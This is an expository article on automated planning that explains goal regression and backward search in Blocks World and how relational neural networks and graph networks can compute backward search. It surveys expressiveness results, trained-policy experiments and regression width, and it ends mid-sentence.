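# Whether neural policies can carry out backward search, and how to tell when a trained one does

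## Planning problems, backward search and neural policies

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions to turn a given situation into a desired one. Backward search is one of its oldest methods. It starts from the goal, picks an action that could come last, works out what must be true just before that action, and makes that the new goal. It repeats these steps until everything the new goal requires is already true in the given situation.

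Researchers also train neural networks on the same kind of problem. Such a network normally takes the current situation and the goal and outputs a single action rather than a whole plan. It runs again once that action has changed the situation. If its actions are consistently the first steps of short plans, its layers may be carrying out some form of search, or they may be computing a rule that makes search unnecessary. To define the difference between these possibilities and tell which is true, we need an exact account of what backward search does and what a network's layers can compute.

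### States, atoms and actions

The usual way of writing down a planning problem comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a still unfinished program for a robot that had to rearrange objects and find its way around. The program represented the world as a collection of logical formulas. Each action had a precondition, which specified when the action was possible, and two lists of formulas, one to add after the action and one to delete.

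The two lists were a response to the frame problem. Most actions leave most of the world unchanged, and an earlier theorem-proving system needed special axioms to state this. After every movement of the robot, that system might have to prove that a box across the room was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an action changes and assumed that everything else stayed the same. This also helps backward search, because a fact that an action does not affect can be carried back through it unchanged.

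Later work kept the lists and simplified the logic. The relevant version here comes from *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023), the main theoretical study of how backward search and neural networks relate. A state is a set of atoms, which are basic facts such as on(B, A), "block B is on block A". Atoms in the set are true and all others are false. An action *a* has three sets of atoms: its preconditions pre(*a*), its add effects add(*a*) and its delete effects del(*a*). The action is possible in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). The goal is a single atom. This is not very restrictive, because adding a "finish" action with all the goals as its preconditions turns a problem with several goals into a problem with one.

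The standard toy domain is Blocks World, which consists of a table, some blocks, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The domain has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack(x, y): lift x off y | on(x, y), clear(x), handsfree | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handsfree |
| pick-table(x): lift x off the table | on-table(x), clear(x), handsfree | holding(x) | on-table(x), clear(x), handsfree |
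| stack(x, y): put x on y | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handsfree | holding(x), clear(y) |
| place-table(x): put x on the table | holding(x) | on-table(x), clear(x), handsfree | holding(x) |

In a tower of four blocks, A is on the table, B on A, C on B and D on C, and the hand is empty. This initial state has six atoms: on-table(A), on(B, A), on(C, B), on(D, C), clear(D) and handsfree. The goal is clear(A), which means that nothing is on A.

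The shortest plan is to lift D off and put it on the table, do the same with C, and then lift B. It takes five actions, because three blocks have to come off and the hand must release the first two. An example this easy lets the reader follow the backward search atom by atom.

### One step backwards

Goal regression is the single step out of which backward search is made. Given a set *G* of atoms that must hold after an action *a*, it returns the atoms that must hold before. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Progression and Regression Search*, a set of lecture notes from Basel, define it for STRIPS problems in a form equivalent to this:

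regress(*G*, *a*) = (*G* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*), provided that *G* ∩ del(*a*) = ∅.

Regression rejects an action that deletes any fact in *G*, because that action cannot be the last one before the fact is needed. Otherwise, it removes from the requirements every fact the action adds, since the action will supply them, and then adds the action's preconditions. The removal has to come first because an action may need a fact that it also leaves true afterwards, and that fact must stay in the set.

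Helmert and Röger point out that a state satisfies the regressed set exactly when applying the action in that state produces a state that satisfies the original set.

Plain backward search applies this step recursively. In Mao and colleagues' version, the program first checks whether the initial state contains the goal set, and if so, returns the empty plan. Otherwise, it considers every action that adds at least one atom of the goal set and deletes none. For each one, it regresses the goal set through the action and calls itself on the result, skipping any goal set it is already working on to avoid loops. When a call succeeds, the program appends the action to the returned plan, and it keeps the shortest plan it finds.

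On the tower, the branch that leads to the five-action plan looks like this.

| Action regressed through | Resulting goal set | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | clear(A) | 1 |
| unstack(B, A) | on(B, A), clear(B), handsfree | 3 |
| place-table(C) | on(B, A), clear(B), holding(C) | 3 |
| unstack(C, B) | on(B, A), on(C, B), clear(C), handsfree | 4 |
| place-table(D) | on(B, A), on(C, B), clear(C), holding(D) | 4 |
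| unstack(D, C) | on(B, A), on(C, B), on(D, C), clear(D), handsfree | 5 |

All five atoms in the last row are true in the initial state, so the search stops. The plan is the sequence of actions read from the bottom of the table to the top. The sixth atom of the initial state, on-table(A), does not appear in the table because the plan doesn't depend on it. The same plan would work if A stood on a fifth block. A goal set describes every state from which the rest of the plan would succeed, and the initial state only has to be one of them.

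The third step shows most clearly how the set of requirements changes. Lifting C off B achieves two of the three requirements, clear(B) and holding(C), so both are removed. The action's preconditions then add three new atoms. The other requirement, on(B, A), stays in the set from the first regression to the last because no action changes it. Each block that comes off leaves one such atom in the set, so taller towers produce larger sets.

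### Where the searching comes in

The program had to find the choices that worked. The table shows only those choices, so the method looks like a calculation with one possible outcome.

Seven actions add clear(A). The hand could unstack B, C or D from A, put A down on the table, or stack A on B, C or D (a block that the hand has just put down is clear). None of the seven deletes clear(A), so regression accepts them all, but six are useless. C or D can only come off A if the hand has put it there, which required A to be clear already. The hand can only put A down if it has picked A up, which also required A to be clear. The program does not detect this immediately. Regressing clear(A) through place-table(A) gives the goal set holding(A), and regressing that through pick-table(A) gives on-table(A), clear(A), handsfree. This is the original goal plus two more conditions, so the check for repeated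 goal sets, which only catches identical sets, misses it.

One level further back, the goal set is on(B, A), clear(B), handsfree, and nineteen actions add at least one of these atoms. Regression rejects unstack(C, B), the action a person would probably try next to clear B, because lifting C fills the hand and so deletes handsfree. The robot cannot lift B while it is still holding C, so an action that puts C down has to come in between. Regression also rejects stacking any block on B, because that deletes clear(B).

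The deletion test removes six of the nineteen actions in this way. Of the thirteen that remain, only two lie on a five-action plan: putting C on the table and putting C on D. Some of the others lead to impossible states. Place-table(B) adds both clear(B) and handsfree and deletes nothing in the set, so regression accepts it and returns on(B, A), holding(B), which requires B to be on A and in the hand at once. No such state can occur, but the four action descriptions don't rule it out. The program therefore continues searching from it, and one of the next goal sets has B on both A and C at the same time.

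Forward search, which starts from the present state and tries actions until one reaches the goal, does not have this particular problem. Four blocks and one hand give 25 possible atoms and so about 33.5 million sets of atoms, but only 125 of those sets describe an arrangement that could exist. A forward search that starts from one of these 125 arrangements can reach only others among them. For this tower, forward search is also easier than backward search because only one action is possible at the start.

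Forward search is still not better in general, because it has to consider every possible action, including those irrelevant to the goal, and on a table with fifty towers there are many. The two directions are also asymmetric. Helmert and Röger note that applying an action to a state leads to one next state, while many different states may have come before it, which is why backward search works with descriptions of sets of states. This lets it handle a great many states at once, but when goals are arbitrary logical formulas, even recognising that two descriptions are duplicates becomes a hard problem.

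Mao and colleagues observe that backward search takes as much work as forward search in the worst case. With *N* atoms there are 2^*N* possible states, and also 2^*N* possible goal sets if goals can only require atoms to be true. Ruml's *Lecture 17, CS 730* gives 3^*N* for the backward direction, which is the count when each atom can be required true, required false or left open. Mao and colleagues choose the backward direction because regression rules show, one action at a time, which facts a search has to keep track of, and this is useful for working out how much a network would need to store.

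### Planners and policies

A planner takes an initial state and a goal and returns a whole sequence of actions. A policy is a function π(*s*, *g*) from the current state and the goal to the next action. To solve a problem with a policy, one applies it, carries out the action, and repeats this from the resulting state until the goal holds. Such a policy has no memory between calls. After the hand has lifted D, the policy sees only a state in which the hand holds D, and from that alone it must output place-table(D) and not, for instance, stack(D, C). Stacking D on C would undo the previous move, and the policy could repeat the two moves forever.

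A policy can solve some planning problems without much foresight. In Blocks World, a policy that picks up any clear block and puts it on the table will eventually clear block A, however the other blocks are arranged. But its plans are longer than necessary, and the interesting policies are those that always output the first action of a short plan.

Such a policy has to take account of later steps, as adding a second tower shows. This tower stands beside the tower of A, B, C and D, and has E at the bottom, F on E and G on F. The hand can now lift D or G. Lifting D is the first step towards clear(A), while lifting G wastes time. If D and G swap places, the right action is to lift G, although A, B, the relation between them and the goal are unchanged. The right action therefore depends on which block sits three above A, a fact that backward search brings in only at the fifth regression.

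So a good policy must compute something that depends on the whole chain, but that doesn't mean it has to search. The rule "follow the tower upwards from A and lift whatever is at the top" also gives the right first action, without trying any alternatives. This rule and a full backward search can be indistinguishable as functions from states to actions.

### Networks that work on any number of objects

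An ordinary feed-forward network is poorly suited to this sort of policy. With one input per atom, it would need 25 inputs for four blocks and 36 for five, so the weights for one size would not work for the other. Relational neural networks avoid this problem by storing features of objects and groups of objects, and reusing the same weights for all of them.

The Neural Logic Machine, which Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, introduced, is a convenient example because one can read each part of a layer as a piece of logic. Suppose the network stores a vector *h*(x) for every object and a vector *e*(x, y) for every ordered pair of objects. (It can also store one vector for the situation as a whole, which is left out here.) The entries lie between 0 and 1, and one can think of them as degrees of truth. A layer computes new vectors from the old ones:

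*h*′(x) = *f*₁( *h*(x), max over y of *e*(x, y), min over y of *e*(x, y) )

*e*′(x, y) = *f*₂( *h*(x), *e*(x, y), *h*(y), *e*(y, x) )

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are small ordinary networks with trained weights. The layer applies the same *f*₁ to every object and the same *f*₂ to every pair, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of blocks. The maximum represents "there is some y such that", and the minimum represents "for all y". In the second line, each pair receives the features of both its members and those of the same pair in reverse order, so a feature for "x is on y" can become one for "y is on x".

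Let one entry of *e*(x, y) be 1 when y sits on x and 0 otherwise. For A, this entry is 1 when y is B and 0 when y is C or D, so its maximum over y is 1, which means something is on A. For D, the entry is always 0, so the maximum is 0. If *f*₁ changes a maximum of 1 to 0 and a maximum of 0 to 1, a single layer computes the new object feature clear(x), which is 0 for A, B and C and 1 for D.

The next layer can combine this with the pair feature to compute "y sits on x, and y is clear", which is true only when x is C and y is D. The layer after that takes the maximum over y and marks C as having a clear block directly on top of it. In this way, the information that D is clear moves one block down the tower in two layers, and it needs more layers to reach A.

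The depth of such a network is the number of layers applied one after another, and its breadth is the largest number of objects that a single stored feature describes. The network above has breadth 2, and a network that stored a vector for every group of five blocks would have breadth 5. The number of stored vectors grows quickly with breadth. With 50 blocks, there are 2,450 ordered pairs, 117,600 ordered triples and about 254 million ordered groups of five. Mao and colleagues assume that the number of entries in each vector stays below a fixed bound and leave it out of their analysis.

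Extra layers cannot always make up for missing breadth. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks* that a network of breadth *B*, given enough layers, can compute any property that a first-order logic formula with *B* variables can express, including formulas that count ("at least three blocks are clear"). For some of these formulas, breadth *B* − 1 is not enough at any depth. Dong and colleagues illustrate the need to consider more than pairs of objects with the rule that x stands in a relation to z if some y links the two, which requires looking at three objects together.

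Graph neural networks also fit this description, though their breadth is counted slightly differently. The common kind stores one vector per object, and in each layer every object receives messages from those it is connected to. Luo and colleagues prove that a graph network which stores vectors for groups of *B* objects is as expressive as a Neural Logic Machine of breadth *B* + 1. An ordinary graph network has *B* = 1, so it counts as breadth 2. This matches how it works, since a message along an edge involves two objects even though the network stores nothing about the pair afterwards.

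Mao and colleagues also count transformers, the architecture behind current language models, among the relational networks. When a transformer receives one input vector per block, each layer compares every block with every other, uses the comparisons to set how much each block contributes, and adds up the contributions, with the same weights for all blocks. A language model fits this description less closely, because its input vectors stand for pieces of text in a fixed order, and a block may appear in several of them or share one with something else. Depth has the same meaning for a language model, but breadth is harder to determine.

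Any of these networks can serve as a policy if its input includes the goal as an extra feature. For the goal clear(A), this feature could be 1 for A and 0 for every other block. The last layer can output the action directly, with place-table(x) corresponding to a feature of an object and unstack(x, y) to a feature of a pair.

Mao and colleagues prove that some setting of the weights makes the network's layers carry out backward search, by constructing one. The goal sets in the tower example grew with the number of blocks, which suggests that the network may need more breadth for larger problems. Planning in general is also PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as anything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time), so there is no reason to expect the required depth and breadth to stay small for every problem. The construction doesn't show whether training ever arrives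 at weights like these, or whether someone who has only the trained network could tell. Training may well produce different weights that give the same actions.

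## Compiling plain backward search into a relational neural network

Compiling an algorithm into a neural network means setting the weights by construction, without training, so that the layers carry out the algorithm. For backward search, Mao and colleagues write each step as a logical formula and rely on a general result about which formulas a relational network can compute, instead of setting the weights one at a time. The same result applies to trained networks, including those that don't search, and it explains why ordinary graph networks fail on some planning problems.

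### From formulas to layers

Leaving aside a block in the robot's hand, x is clear when no block sits on it:

clear(x) = ¬∃y on(y, x)

This formula has two variables, x and y, and one quantifier, ∃y ("there is some y such that"). In the single layer that computes clear(x), taking the maximum over y implements ∃y, and swapping 0 and 1 implements ¬. The network needs a feature for every pair of blocks before the maximum, but only one for every block after it.

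Luo and colleagues describe the general translation with two operations. *Expand* copies a feature of a group of objects to every group formed by adding one object at the end. *Reduce* takes the maximum or minimum of a feature over all choices of the last object in a group, which leaves a feature of the remaining objects. If it sums the values instead, the layer can count. The small networks inside each layer handle "and", "or" and "not". The number of variables in a formula determines the breadth, since it limits how many objects a single feature has to describe.

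The number of layers a network needs grows in proportion to how deeply the formula's quantifiers are nested. In Mao and colleagues' example, the formula ∃x ∀y ∀z p(x, y, z) takes three layers, one for each quantifier, because the network must evaluate the innermost one first. Quantifiers that stand side by side can share a layer. The exact number depends on the architecture. For example, a Neural Logic Machine may need an extra layer to form an "and" over pairs.

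A formula can use the same letter twice. "There is a clear block directly on x" is

∃y ( on(y, x) ∧ ¬∃x on(x, y) )

where the inner ∃x introduces a new block under an old name. This works because whether y is clear has nothing to do with the first x, so the network can compute it as a feature of y alone and bring the first x back in afterwards. With the same two letters one can write "there are at least twenty blocks stacked above x", at the price of about twenty nested quantifiers.

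The link between variables and this kind of computation is older than graph networks. Weisfeiler and Leman devised a procedure that tests whether two graphs differ by colouring their nodes. In each round, every node gets a new colour that depends on its old one and on its neighbours' colours. A layer of a graph network does much the same with vectors, so two nodes that share a colour in every round also get the same vector, whatever the weights. A stronger version colours groups of *k* nodes. Cai, Fürer and Immerman showed in 1992 that this version distinguishes two graphs exactly when some formula with *k* + 1 variables and counting does. Luo and colleagues use this theorem to prove that a network with too little breadth can fail however deep it is. An ordinary graph network corresponds to *k* = 1, so the matching logic has two variables, as Grohe explains in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*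 (2021).

Barceló and colleagues (2020) proved two theorems about which logical properties graph networks can compute, and *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) restates them and applies them to planning. Among the properties of an object that first-order logic can express, an ordinary graph network can compute exactly those in graded modal logic, the part of two-variable logic in which every quantifier ranges over the neighbours of the current object. For example, the network can compute "at least two neighbours of x are red" but not "there is a red object somewhere", because the red object may not be connected to x. If every layer also gives each object a summary of all the others, the network can compute any formula of two-variable logic with counting.

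*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) drops the restriction to first-order properties for networks with bounded aggregation, which count neighbours only up to a fixed limit, and shows that these networks have exactly the power of graded modal logic. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the depth of a formula in that logic as the deepest nesting of its neighbour quantifiers. Nothing more than that many links away can affect whether the formula is true. Each network layer passes information along one link, so here too the number of layers matches the depth of nesting.

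### Why "two blocks above" needs a third variable

The relation "x is two blocks above y" is

∃z ( on(x, z) ∧ on(z, y) )

and here no letter is free for reuse. While z runs through the blocks, the formula still needs x to check the first part and y to check the second.

Two towers of three blocks show that no formula can avoid the third letter. The first tower has B on A and C on B, and the second has E on D and F on E. C is two blocks above A but not above D, so a network that computes the relation must give the pairs (C, A) and (C, D) different features.

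A network of breadth 2 can never tell the two pairs apart. They start with the same features, because in neither pair is one block directly on the other. A and D also start with the same features, since each is at the bottom of a three-block tower. A layer computes a pair's new features from its old ones and those of its two members, so both pairs get the same features again. A and D also continue to match, because swapping the towers turns everything A is compared with into everything D is compared with. This holds at every layer and for any weights, even if the network can count. A network of breadth 3 can easily tell the pairs apart by computing "x is on z and z is on y" for every triple and taking the maximum over z.

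Two variables are enough again if the input marks y, for instance because the goal is about y. Then "x is two blocks above the marked block" becomes ∃y ( on(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( on(y, x) ∧ marked(x) ) ). So a goal such as clear(A) doesn't require a third variable, even though the right first action may depend on a block far above A. The network needs the third variable when it has to relate many unmarked pairs at once.

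### Trained policies that run into the limit

Ståhlberg and colleagues used this logic to predict which planning problems a graph network could learn to solve. Their network stores one vector per object and has 30 layers. They trained it on small problems to estimate the number of actions in the shortest plan from a given state. The policy always moves to the next state with the lowest estimate.

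For several domains, they also wrote the true number as a sum of logical conditions. When the goal is to clear a block with *k* others above it, the number is 2*k* − 1, plus 1 if the hand is holding something. For the four-block tower, this gives the correct number, 5. Two variables were enough in every domain they analysed except Rovers, in which vehicles on another planet collect samples and each vehicle has its own map of passable routes. Finding the nearest vehicle requires a formula that relates three objects, because whether vehicle r can drive from x to y depends on all three.

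The trained policies reached the goal in all 306 larger test problems from eleven tasks, and took the shortest route in all but six, which were all in Rovers. This closely matches the prediction, but the same network with sums in place of (smoothed) maxima found only 242 shortest plans and left 36 problems unsolved, some of them in domains where two variables suffice. Ståhlberg and colleagues say that the theory doesn't explain this difference. The logic can show that no setting of the weights will solve a problem, but not whether training will find a good setting when one exists.

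The limit is consistent with 20 of the 26 Rovers problems getting shortest plans, because it only rules out a network that is right on every problem in the domain. A network without a third variable can still be right on many of them. A smaller domain called Vacuum, in which robot vacuum cleaners have to clean one dirty spot, gave a sharper test, with 20 problems of each kind. When every robot had its own map, the policy found the shortest plan for only 1 problem, or 4 when the number of robots was limited to five. When all the robots shared one map, it found the shortest plan for all 20. The trouble therefore came from the separate maps and not from having several robots, since with a shared map it no longer matters which robot drives from x to y, and the third variable disappears.

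In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Finding a package's city requires joining "the package is at this location" to "this location is in that city", which again takes three variables. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, tested a similar network on 28 such problems. It solved 17 when they barred the policy from revisiting states and none otherwise, and its plans were nearly ten times as long as the shortest ones.

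They then added the missing relations to the input as extra atoms, including one that links each package directly to its city. When barred from revisiting states, the policy now solved all 28 problems, though its plans were still more than five times as long as the shortest ones in the cases that could be compared. Without the bar, it solved only 4, with plans close to the shortest, so the missing variable was only part of the problem. In the 2021 experiments, the network had solved all eight Logistics problems optimally, but each goal was a single atom. The third variable was probably unnecessary there because a single destination is easy to mark.

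Adding atoms by hand only works if someone knows which relations are missing. The general remedy is more breadth, which takes much more memory and computation. A graph network that stores a vector for every triple has the power of three-variable logic, but 50 objects form 125,000 triples (counting those that repeat an object), and message-passing time grows with the fourth power of the number of objects. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) presents a compromise, a network that stores vectors for pairs and lets the pair (x, y) receive messages from (x, z) and (z, y) together, which is what "two blocks above" requires. The version that does this with the least computation joins two pairs only if the members of each already occur together in some true atom.

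The table compares this version with an ordinary graph network on five domains that need three variables. Each domain had 20 test problems, and the plan lengths are averages over the solved problems.

| Domain | Ordinary network: solved | Plan length | Joined pairs: solved | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (keys and locked doors) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Logistics | 10 | 51 | 20 | 52 |
| Rovers | 9 | 288 | 14 | 118 |
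| Vacuum | 20 | 215 | 20 | 9 |
| Visitall (cells given by coordinates) | 5 | 178 | 20 | 91 |

In Vacuum, the ordinary network's robots wandered until they happened to reach the dirty spot, and a count of solved problems would not have shown this. Visitall, where a robot has to visit a set of grid cells, is in the table only because the input describes each cell by two coordinates. In a version with one object per cell, two variables are enough, and the ordinary network solved 18 of 22 problems. The number of variables a domain needs therefore depends partly on how it is encoded.

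More expressive networks did not always do better. Edge Transformers, a type of transformer that can in principle match the expressive power of three-variable logic, solved no Logistics problems and only one Grid problem. A network that joined all pairs, whether or not they occurred in true atoms, solved 15 of the 20 Logistics problems, fewer than the version that joined only some pairs. Ståhlberg and colleagues suggest that the relevant combinations are easier to find when there are fewer of them.

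### Backward search, one layer at a time

Mao and colleagues choose the network's weights themselves, which avoids the difficulties of training. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns plain backward search, the recursive program that regresses the goal through every suitable action. The network follows all branches at once, whereas the program follows one at a time and backs up when it fails.

Layer *d* holds a collection Goal^*d* of sets of atoms. Each set has the property that any state which contains it has a plan of *d* actions to the goal. At layer 0 the collection has one member, the set that contains just the goal atom. One rule then produces each layer from the one before:

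if *G* is in Goal^*d* and *G* ∩ del(*a*) = ∅, then (*G* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*) is in Goal^(*d*+1).

This is the regression rule, which the network now applies to every set in the collection and every action *a* at once. The program also required that *a* add at least one atom of *G*, but Mao and colleagues leave this condition out of the proof. Without the condition, the network finds the same plans but also keeps useless larger sets, so the complexity estimate below assumes the condition is kept.

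A network's features describe groups of objects, so it has no obvious place to store a collection of sets of atoms. The construction therefore gives every pattern of atoms its own entry in each group's vector, and the objects in the group replace the variables in the pattern. For example, one entry in the vector for a group (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) stands for the pattern "on(x₂, x₁), clear(x₂), handsfree". If this entry is 1 at layer *d* in the vector for (A, B, C, D), then {on(B, A), clear(B), handsfree} is one of the sets in Goal^*d*.

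A regression step connects two entries. If regressing pattern *q* through some action gives pattern *r*, then *r* becomes 1 at the next layer wherever *q* was 1. This rule is the same for every group of blocks, so the network can use one set of weights for all of them. The rule is an ordinary logical formula with as many variables as the group has members, so, by the correspondence with logic, a relational network can compute it.

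For the four-block tower with the goal clear(A), layer 0 holds the set {clear(A)}. Layer 1 holds seven sets, one for each action that could make A clear. Only one of them, {on(B, A), clear(B), handsfree}, leads to the five-action plan. Layer 2 holds every set that regression produces from these seven, including the next one on the plan's branch, {on(B, A), clear(B), holding(C)}. It also holds impossible sets, such as the one that requires B to be both on A and in the hand. These take up space but can't cause a wrong action, because no actual state contains them.

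The network chooses its action by comparing these sets with the current state. If regressing a set in Goal^*d* through *a* gives atoms that are all true now, then *a* is possible now and begins a plan of *d* + 1 actions. The network outputs the action for which this happens at the smallest *d*, so the plan is as short as possible. On the tower, the first match comes at the fifth regression, which regresses on(B, A), on(C, B), clear(C) and holding(D) through unstack(D, C), so the network outputs that action.

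The network doesn't output the rest of the plan, which is implicit in its layers. After the hand has lifted D, the network starts again from the new state, finds a match after four regressions and outputs place-table(D). A planner would search once and return all five actions, whereas the policy searches five times, finding matches after 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 regressions, or 15 in total. Because the distance to the goal falls by one with each action, the policy can't loop, even though it has no memory of its earlier actions.

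### What the construction costs

The shortest plan has *T* actions, so the network needs *T* rounds of regression. Each round takes a constant number of layers, so the depth is O(*T*). Let *k* be the number of atoms in the largest goal set and β the largest number of objects in a single atom. A set of *k* atoms can mention at most β·*k* different objects, so the breadth in the theorem is β·*k*.

Suppose *m* blocks stand above A. The final goal set on the plan's branch has *m* + 2 atoms: one for the block that each of these *m* blocks sits on, one for the top block being clear, and one for the hand being empty. In Blocks World β is 2, because on(x, y) involves two blocks and no atom involves more. The stated breadth is therefore 2(*m* + 2), or 10 for the four-block tower, where *m* = 3.

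The theorem takes *k* from the whole search, including useless branches, which can produce larger sets. For example, a branch that needlessly picks D and C up from the table and puts them down again reaches seven atoms within five regressions. A network can find the shortest plan without these larger sets, so the plan's own branch is the fairer measure.

Even 10 is far more than the tower needs. The bound allows two new blocks for every atom, but the five atoms on(B, A), on(C, B), on(D, C), clear(D) and handsfree mention only four blocks between them. Neighbouring atoms share a block, clear(D) adds none, and handsfree mentions none at all. Breadth *m* + 1 is enough to hold every set on the plan's branch. (With four blocks in the world, a group of ten would have to repeat some of them anyway.)

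The smaller figure also grows with the tower. The next table gives the number of ordered groups of distinct blocks that a network of breadth *m* + 1 must store if the world contains no blocks outside the tower.

| Blocks in the tower | Actions in the plan | Stated breadth | Breadth that suffices | Groups to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 17 | 22 | 10 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 37 | 42 | 20 | 2.4 billion billion |

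Every group also needs a vector with an entry for each pattern of atoms. Four blocks can form 25 atoms, which gives 68,405 patterns of one to five atoms. The stated breadth for the same small tower is ten, and a group of ten different blocks would give 121 atoms and about 208 million patterns. The theorem doesn't account for these longer vectors, because Mao and colleagues assume that vector length is bounded. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed breadth, but here the breadth increases.

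Tall towers also defeat the purpose of a relational network, which is to use the same weights for problems of any size. A compiled network of breadth 4 can handle any number of extra blocks on the table, but a fifth block on the tower requires a broader network with new weights.

Mao and colleagues themselves don't consider the construction practical for large problems. Adding objects can make the required depth grow exponentially, and goal sets can in turn grow exponentially as the network gets deeper. The first reason holds for domains whose shortest plans are that long, but clearing a block takes only 2*m* − 1 actions. The second seems too pessimistic for the actions defined here. Each regression removes at least one atom and adds at most the action's preconditions, of which Blocks World has three, so a goal set grows by at most two atoms per step. The number of different goal sets, however,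 can grow exponentially. If the length of the plans has a fixed limit, so does the size of the goal sets, and a network of fixed depth and breadth can run the whole search.

Clearing a block requires less breadth than the theorem's upper bound. The formula 2*k* − 1 needs only two variables, and the trained graph network that Ståhlberg and colleagues tested, which stores no groups, found shortest plans for all eleven of its block-clearing problems, which had 12 to 17 objects. The compiled search needs more breadth because it stores atoms such as on(B, A) from when they enter the goal set until the search ends, although no action in the plan affects on(B, A) before the last action uses it. Mao and colleagues' less demanding construction tracks an atom only when later steps might undo it.

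## Regression width and the smaller network it allows

Serialized goal regression is a variant of backward search that works on an action's preconditions one at a time, in a chosen order, while protecting what it has already achieved. This avoids keeping every requirement in one growing set. For some problems it needs to protect very few atoms, and Mao and colleagues use this to get a network whose breadth stays the same however tall the tower is.

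### One precondition at a time

The search works with rules of the form

g ← p₁, p₂, …, pₙ ‖ *a*

which means: to achieve the atom g, achieve p₁, then p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and then carry out the action *a*. The atoms p₁ to pₙ are the preconditions of *a* in some order, and g is one of its add effects. While the search works on one precondition, it may not use any action that deletes an earlier one. If a precondition is false, the search treats it as a new goal and looks for a rule to achieve it, and whatever was under protection before stays under protection.

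For the four-block tower, the useful rule is

clear(A) ← on(B, A), clear(B), handsfree ‖ unstack(B, A)

B is on A already, so the search turns to clear(B). This takes the same kind of rule one block higher, with on(C, B), clear(C) and handsfree as preconditions. For clear(C), the preconditions are on(D, C), clear(D) and handsfree, which are all true, so unstack(D, C) becomes the first action of the plan. The search continues from the state after this action. C is now clear, but the hand holds D, so handsfree is no longer true and the search has to achieve it again. The whole plan comes about like this:

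| Action | Atom it achieves | Atom that needs protection meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| unstack(D, C) | clear(C) | none |
| place-table(D) | handsfree | clear(C) |
| unstack(C, B) | clear(B) | none |
| place-table(C) | handsfree | clear(B) |
| unstack(B, A) | clear(A) | none |

When the hand holds C, putting C back on B empties the hand in one action, just as putting it on the table does, but it also undoes the work of clearing B. The search avoids this mistake only because clear(B) is protected at that point.

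The order of the preconditions also matters. If the search takes handsfree before clear(B), it counts handsfree as achieved, because the hand is empty at the start, and protects it from then on. Each of the seven actions that could make B clear either fills the hand or requires B to be in the hand already, so the search fails. Of the six possible orders of the three preconditions, the three that put clear(B) before handsfree work here. The position of on(B, A) makes no difference, because on(B, A) is true from the start and the plans for the other two preconditions don't change it. Plain backward search never has to choose an order, since it carries all the preconditions in one set.

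### When one plan per precondition isn't enough

The basic algorithm keeps only one shortest plan for each precondition, so it can fail even when a good order exists. A three-block problem in *Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026) shows this, although the paper discusses it in connection with forward search. A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is on(C, A). The last action must be stack(C, A), whose preconditions are clear(A) and holding(C).

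If the search takes clear(A) first, it finds the atom true and protects it. It can then never lift A, because lifting a block deletes its clear atom, and it can't get to C without lifting A. If the search takes holding(C) first, it finds a plan of five actions. After the hand has put A on the table and lifted B, it can put B on the table or on A, and both choices lead to a shortest plan for holding(C). If B goes on A, however, A is covered when the hand picks up C, and the search can't clear A without letting go of C.

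One remedy is to keep all the plans instead of one. Mao and colleagues describe a version of the algorithm that does this and always finds a shortest plan if there is one. In the worst case its running time grows as 3^*N* for *N* atoms, because an atom can be false, true, or true and protected. That is worse than the 2^*N* of plain backward search, and they doubt this version is practical. They look instead for the problems that the one-plan version can handle.

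Let Opt(*s*, *G*, *c*) be the set of all shortest plans that lead from state *s* to a state where every atom in *G* is true, without deleting any atom in *c* on the way. A rule for g under the protected set *c* is *optimally serializable* in *s* if it meets two conditions:

1. For every *i*, take any plan in Opt(*s*, {p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁}, *c*) and let *s*′ be the state it leads to. Following it with any plan in Opt(*s*′, {pᵢ}, *c* ∪ {p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁}) gives a plan in Opt(*s*, {p₁, …, pᵢ}, *c*).
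2. Any plan in Opt(*s*, {p₁, …, pₙ}, *c*), followed by *a*, is in Opt(*s*, {g}, *c*).

Under this definition, the search can keep any shortest plan for the earlier preconditions and extend it to cover the next one, and the result is still as short as possible. The plan that leaves B on A cannot be extended this way. Theorem 3.1 states that when optimally serializable rules are enough to solve a problem, the simple algorithm solves it and returns a shortest plan.

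### Regression width

Serializing the preconditions saves little by itself. While the search clears C, it protects on(B, A) and on(C, B), so the protected set grows with the tower, much as the goal sets of plain backward search do. Most of this protection is unnecessary. A shortest plan for clear(B) never moves B, so on(B, A) stays true without protection.

Mao and colleagues therefore allow a rule to protect, while the search works on pᵢ, only a chosen subset *c*ᵢ of the earlier preconditions, along with the atoms *c* that were already under protection. The width of the rule is |*c*| + max |*c*ᵢ|, the largest number of atoms that the search has to protect at once. For Blocks World they give the rule

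clear(A) ← on(B, A), clear(B), handsfree^{clear(B)} ‖ unstack(B, A)

where the superscript lists what the search protects while it empties the hand. Nothing else needs protection, so the width is 1. The same rule works for each block further up, and the width is 1 for a tower of any height.

Leaving atoms unprotected is safe only under a stricter condition. A rule has *strong* optimally-serializable width *k* if it is optimally serializable, has width *k*, and satisfies

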